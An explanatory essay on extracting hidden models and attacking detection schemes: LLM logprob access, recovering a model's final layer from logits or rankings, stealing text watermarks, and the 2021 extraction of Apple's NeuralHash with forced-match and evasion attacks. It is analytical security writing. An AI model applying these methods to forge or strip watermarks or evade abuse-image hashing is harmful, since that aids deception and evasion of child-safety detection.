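Google has changed several times whether Gemini models return logprobs. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. That October, developers complained in the forum thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* that the 2.5 models had stopped returning them. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reports the same for previews of Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro. When J_Kvt asked about this in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the reply on Google's forum was that "logprobs are no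 longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

OpenAI still offers some access to logprobs. In March 2026, developers in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.1 returned them for the top five tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them for the chosen token but often failed when asked for two or more alternatives. According to one error message in the thread, reasoning models don't support logprobs at all, and the tests that worked seem to have depended on switching reasoning off. According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, customers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If logprobs still require reasoning to be off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't return any.

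### Exact equations and faint biases

The final layer can be recovered so completely because each logit is an exact linear equation in the hidden numbers. For a model of width 1,024, slightly more than 1,024 complete sets of logits are enough, and a thousand more would only reduce rounding errors. Most of the millions of queries were needed because each one revealed the logits of only a few tokens. A red-green watermark, by contrast, only makes some tokens more likely, so an attacker who sees only text has to average many random draws.

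The same hidden layer becomes hard to recover once an API stops returning exact numbers. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas et al., 2026) studies an attacker who sees only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. Tokens whose logits rise and fall together also tend to move up and down the ranking together, so the attacker can estimate the final layer from these correlations. On Pythia 70M, a small open model, the estimate improved with more rankings, but even the best one was so coarse that it could reproduce almost none of the real model's rankings. The researchers extrapolated that a nearly perfect copy might take exponentially many samples, if it is possible at all.

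Their result also weakens Carlini and colleagues' proposed defence of replacing the bias setting with a list of banned tokens. An attacker can record the top token, ban it and ask again until they have the whole ranking. For Pythia's vocabulary, that takes about 50,000 queries per ranking, so the cost alone should deter most people. A provider that wants to publish rankings can also cut them short, and Finlayson and colleagues suggest showing no more tokens than the model's hidden dimension.

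Token probabilities speed up watermark stealing because an attacker can read the odds directly instead of estimating them from sampled text. If an API reports probabilities after adding the watermark's bonus, one response about two otherwise equally likely words replaces the 20 to 190 samples an attacker would need from text alone.

The attacker still has to know that the words would be equally likely without the watermark, and the final layer could in principle help with that too. In the four-word example, the unmarked logit for "grey" is always twice the logit for "sunny" minus the logit for "cold". If the watermark adds 2 to "grey" alone, its logit is 2 higher than this formula predicts, whatever the prompt. Someone who knew the unmarked final layer could look for such mismatches instead of comparing the text with another model's writing.

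Reporting the probabilities from before the bonus is added would hide the mismatch, but it would also give the attacker the unmarked baseline that Jovanović and colleagues had to approximate with a different model. Distortion-free watermarks are also vulnerable, since Reynolds and colleagues' attack relied on token probabilities too. Withholding logprobs removes this source of information, but it doesn't protect against attacks that use only the text.

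## Apple's NeuralHash: a hidden model shipped to users' devices

In August 2021 an outsider copied the entire neural network that was the main part of NeuralHash, a program Apple planned to use to find known images of child sexual abuse. Apple had already installed the network on its customers' phones and computers, so copying it took no queries. By comparison, copying a single layer of one of OpenAI's models took millions of queries because the weights never left OpenAI's servers.

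### Perceptual hashing

A perceptual hash is a short code that software computes from a picture. Pictures that look alike should get the same or nearly the same code, and different pictures should get different codes. With a cryptographic hash, by contrast, changing one pixel produces an unrelated code. A company can use perceptual hashes to recognise a known picture after someone has resized or compressed it, and can keep a list of codes instead of the pictures.

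*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how NeuralHash does this. A network with 1.8 million weights first turns the picture into 128 numbers that represent its visual features. Engineers train such a network to give similar numbers to altered copies of one picture and different numbers to different pictures. The software then reduces the 128 numbers to 96 bits. Each bit records which side of a fixed plane the numbers fall on.

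Suppose there were only two numbers and three bits. The bits record whether the first number is positive, whether the second is positive, and whether the first is larger than the second. A photo with the numbers 0.8 and 0.3 gets the code 111. A compressed copy might have 0.7 and 0.35, which also gives 111. An unrelated photo with −0.4 and 0.6 gets 010.

NeuralHash has no short secret key. Anyone who has the network and the dividing planes can compute the hash of any picture.

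### The plan of August 2021

Apple announced its plan on 5 August 2021, as New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* recounts. It covered only photos that users upload to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage. According to a security document by Apple (2021), the phone would do the following for each upload:

1. compute the photo's NeuralHash;
2. compare it with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images, without learning whether it matches;
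3. put the encrypted result and a reduced copy of the photo, such as a low-resolution version, into a "safety voucher";
4. send the voucher to Apple along with the photo.

The list would contain only hashes supplied independently by at least two child safety organisations in countries with different governments. Educated Guesswork, a security blog, explains that Apple would scramble each hash with a key that only Apple knew. Every phone would carry the list, but the phone's owner couldn't read it.

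Apple's servers could open an account's matching vouchers only if the number of matches exceeded a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) identifies the method as threshold secret sharing, which splits a decryption key into pieces. If two pieces are enough, for example, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece could be a point on that line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. Phones would also send some fake vouchers so that Apple couldn't count the matches in accounts below the threshold.

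Apple chose the threshold to prevent accidental accusations. When it compared 100 million unrelated photos with a list of known abuse images, three matched by mistake. To be cautious, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and it wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any given account to stay below one in a trillion. By that arithmetic, a library could hold about six million photos, and produce about six false matches, before the risk reached the limit. But as Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out, the calculation is no use against someone who makes matching images on purpose. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

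### From a hidden file to the first collision

The network was on people's devices before Apple announced the plan. On Tuesday 17 August, according to OSnews, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published code that reproduced NeuralHash. (The Motherboard report quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) dates this to the Wednesday.) Ygvar said in an announcement, reposted by iHorseHead in *AppleNeuralHash2ONNX*, that the network had been in Apple's software since at least iOS 14.3, under disguised names. Ygvar didn't publish the network file but said others could easily export it from their own devices.

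Within hours, another developer, Cory Cornelius, produced a collision, two different pictures with the same hash. If the hash's 96 bits behaved like coin flips, someone comparing random pictures would need about 2⁴⁸ of them, or 280 trillion, to find a matching pair. Someone who has the network can calculate how each pixel affects each bit, so they don't have to rely on chance.

Struppek and colleagues extracted the network from a Mac and compared their copy with one extracted separately. Across the hashes of 100,000 pictures, 9.6 million bits in total, the two copies differed in one bit. The test didn't compare either copy with Apple's own software, and Ygvar had warned that rounding can make hashes differ by a few bits between devices. Still, no attack on a language model's API has produced a copy nearly as complete.

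### Forced matches and evasion

The copy made two attacks easier. In a forced match, someone alters a harmless picture so its hash matches one on the list, perhaps to incriminate the person who receives it. In evasion, someone alters a listed picture so its hash no longer matches. Struppek and colleagues tested both on 10,000 ordinary photos, using the hashes of 20,580 dog pictures in place of the real list. The last column shows how similar the altered photos looked to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical.

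| Goal | Photos on which it succeeded | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Match a hash on the list | 90.8% | 0.96 |
| Change at least one bit | 100% | 0.9999 |
| Change at least one bit, altering only a few pixels | 98.2% | 0.999 |
| Change more than half of the bits | 100% | 0.96 |

Forced matches sometimes left visible patches of colour. For each photo, the forger in the test could aim for the closest of the 20,580 hashes. A forger who knew only a few real hashes would have less choice.

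The one-bit results matter only if the system requires an exact match. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* says it does, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel read Apple's documents as allowing near-matches too. The last row is therefore the best evidence of evasion, since a hash with more than half its bits changed isn't a near-match.

Hiding the network wouldn't have prevented every failure. Struppek and colleagues found that some ordinary edits, which require no knowledge of NeuralHash, changed more than a quarter of the hash's bits, although moderate compression changed only about 2%. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), however, found NeuralHash and two similar systems fairly robust to evasion and to the reconstruction of pictures from their hashes, but it didn't test forced matches.

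Collisions also occur without tampering. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces and found 12 cases in which clearly different photos shared a hash, the first after about 70,000 photos. They found none in an equally large set of pictures without people. They acknowledge that most of the faces were photographed from the front, which may have made collisions more common than in an ordinary photo library. Apple reproduced their results. This flaw in the hash's accuracy would exist even if nobody had extracted the network.

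### Apple's reply

Apple didn't dispute that the published code was based on NeuralHash. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against*, Apple told Motherboard that outsiders had analysed a generic version, not the final one it would use for iCloud Photos. Apple also said it had never meant the algorithm to be secret. Its documentation invited security researchers to inspect the code and "verify that it behaves as described".

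Apple's main answer was a second, independent perceptual hash, which it would keep secret on its servers. Once an account passed the threshold, the servers would check the reduced copies of the matching photos with this second hash. A picture altered to produce a false match in NeuralHash would probably not match under the second hash. Employees would then review the remaining copies and report the account only if they saw abuse images.

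Apple had explained before the collision that the second hash was there to reject deliberately altered images, in a security document that MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) dates to 13 August. Schneier on Security's *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) complained that Apple hadn't considered attackers of the system as a whole. That criticism seems too harsh on forgery but fairer on evasion, because the second hash is never applied to a photo that NeuralHash has missed.

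A forger would also have needed hashes from the encrypted list, although anyone who had a known abuse image could guess that it was listed and compute its hash. The forger would then have had to get more than 30 altered pictures into the victim's iCloud library. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told Motherboard that the most a forger could do was annoy Apple's reviewers with junk images.

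### A new secret on the server

The second hash would have removed the need to hide NeuralHash. However, *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* argues that the second hash must itself be secret, as well as independent, because someone who knew both hashes could look for a picture that matches on both.

Independence here means that two pictures with the same NeuralHash are unlikely to share the second hash. If the second hash were just a scrambled version of the first, the two codes would look different, but every collision in the first would also be a collision in the second. Apple published no figures on how often the two hashes fail together. Brad Dwyer, of the computer vision company Roboflow, ran the first colliding pair through CLIP, a general-purpose image network from OpenAI, and CLIP distinguished the two images. That is encouraging, but nobody had designed the pair to fool CLIP.

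A server is still a much better place for the secret than a phone, because an attacker can't copy the program and study it at home. They would also get far less feedback than from a public watermark detector, since the phone never receives the match result. If the hash did leak, Apple could replace it and ask the child safety organisations to recompute their lists, without updating any phones.

But outsiders can't inspect a program that stays on a server. Apple wanted people to be able to check that the system looked only for abuse images, and Educated Guesswork notes that Apple could use the second hash to apply a different list in each country without researchers seeing any change on phones. Publishing the second hash would have addressed that concern but also helped forgers.

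Keeping a hash unpublished doesn't always work either. Microsoft has never disclosed the details of PhotoDNA, the perceptual hash that many large platforms use to find abuse images, but leaked code let researchers compute it. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, March 2026) describes mathematically a function whose hashes matched PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. The researchers' attacks to force or evade a match almost always succeeded, taking seconds or minutes on a laptop. CyberInsider reported that Microsoft confirmed at least some of the attacks affect the version in use. More than 150 organisations use PhotoDNA, so its secret had many more ways to leak than Apple's second hash would have had.

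### How the plan ended

Apple postponed the plan on 3 September 2021, less than a month after announcing it. IAPP's *Apple to expand encryption in its cloud backups, halts CSAM rollout* reports that Apple cancelled it in December 2022 while extending encryption in iCloud.

Apple (2023) explained the decision in a letter of 31 August to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group. It wrote that scanning couldn't be done "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users" (quoted in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning*, 2023). IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) lists more specific worries, including new openings for data thieves, bulk surveillance and pressure to search other encrypted messages. None of these depends on anyone having extracted NeuralHash. The collisions may therefore have added to the criticism, but it would be wrong to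 say they ended the plan.

The privacy objections would apply even if the hash were perfect and its secrets were better kept, because they concern whom to trust with the list of images. Critics feared that once phones could search for anything, governments would demand searches for other material, such as political images. Apple promised to refuse, and relied on the rule about two organisations to prevent this. Educated Guesswork replied that two governments could agree to add each other's images.

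Apple has also faced the opposite complaint, in a lawsuit over child sexual abuse material allegedly stored on iCloud. A US judge dismissed the suit in July 2026, saying that protecting children from such material was a matter for lawmakers (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026).

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple hasn't disclosed. A newer version seems to have been on Macs since early 2024, and it produces false matches at about the same rate as the earlier one.

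### Watermarks on users' own devices

Apple's system would have put both the NeuralHash network and an encrypted list of image hashes on each phone, but only the network was easy to copy. The phone had to run the network, so its owner could extract it. The list could stay encrypted because only the server needed the match results. Apple never launched the system, so nobody tested the encrypted list in practice. The distinction between a model that a device must run and data that can stay encrypted also applies to watermarks.

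Anyone can download and run an open-weight language model. If its developer adds a red-green watermark or SynthID-Text, the sampling step marks the text on the user's own computer, where the user can read the key or switch the watermark off. A developer could instead train the model to write marked text without extra software, much as *DITTO*'s student model picked up part of a watermark from its training data. The user would then have no key to read or watermarking step to switch off, but could still retrain the model and study its exact token probabilities without paying for queries or hitting a rate limit.

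A phone that watermarks its own AI-generated pictures has a similar weakness. If it uses a learned encoder like the one in SynthID for images, its owner can extract the encoder instead of estimating the watermark pattern from thousands of images.

Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes are more like Apple's encrypted list. The detection key can stay on a server, so reverse-engineering a user's device doesn't reveal it, but the watermark is still easy to forge.

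To prevent forgery, each device could sign its pictures with its own secret key. The key is short enough to keep in a protected chip that signs files without releasing it. If someone does extract the key, the company can revoke it for that device alone. But an owner who controls the rest of the phone's software may still be able to get the chip to sign a picture from somewhere else.
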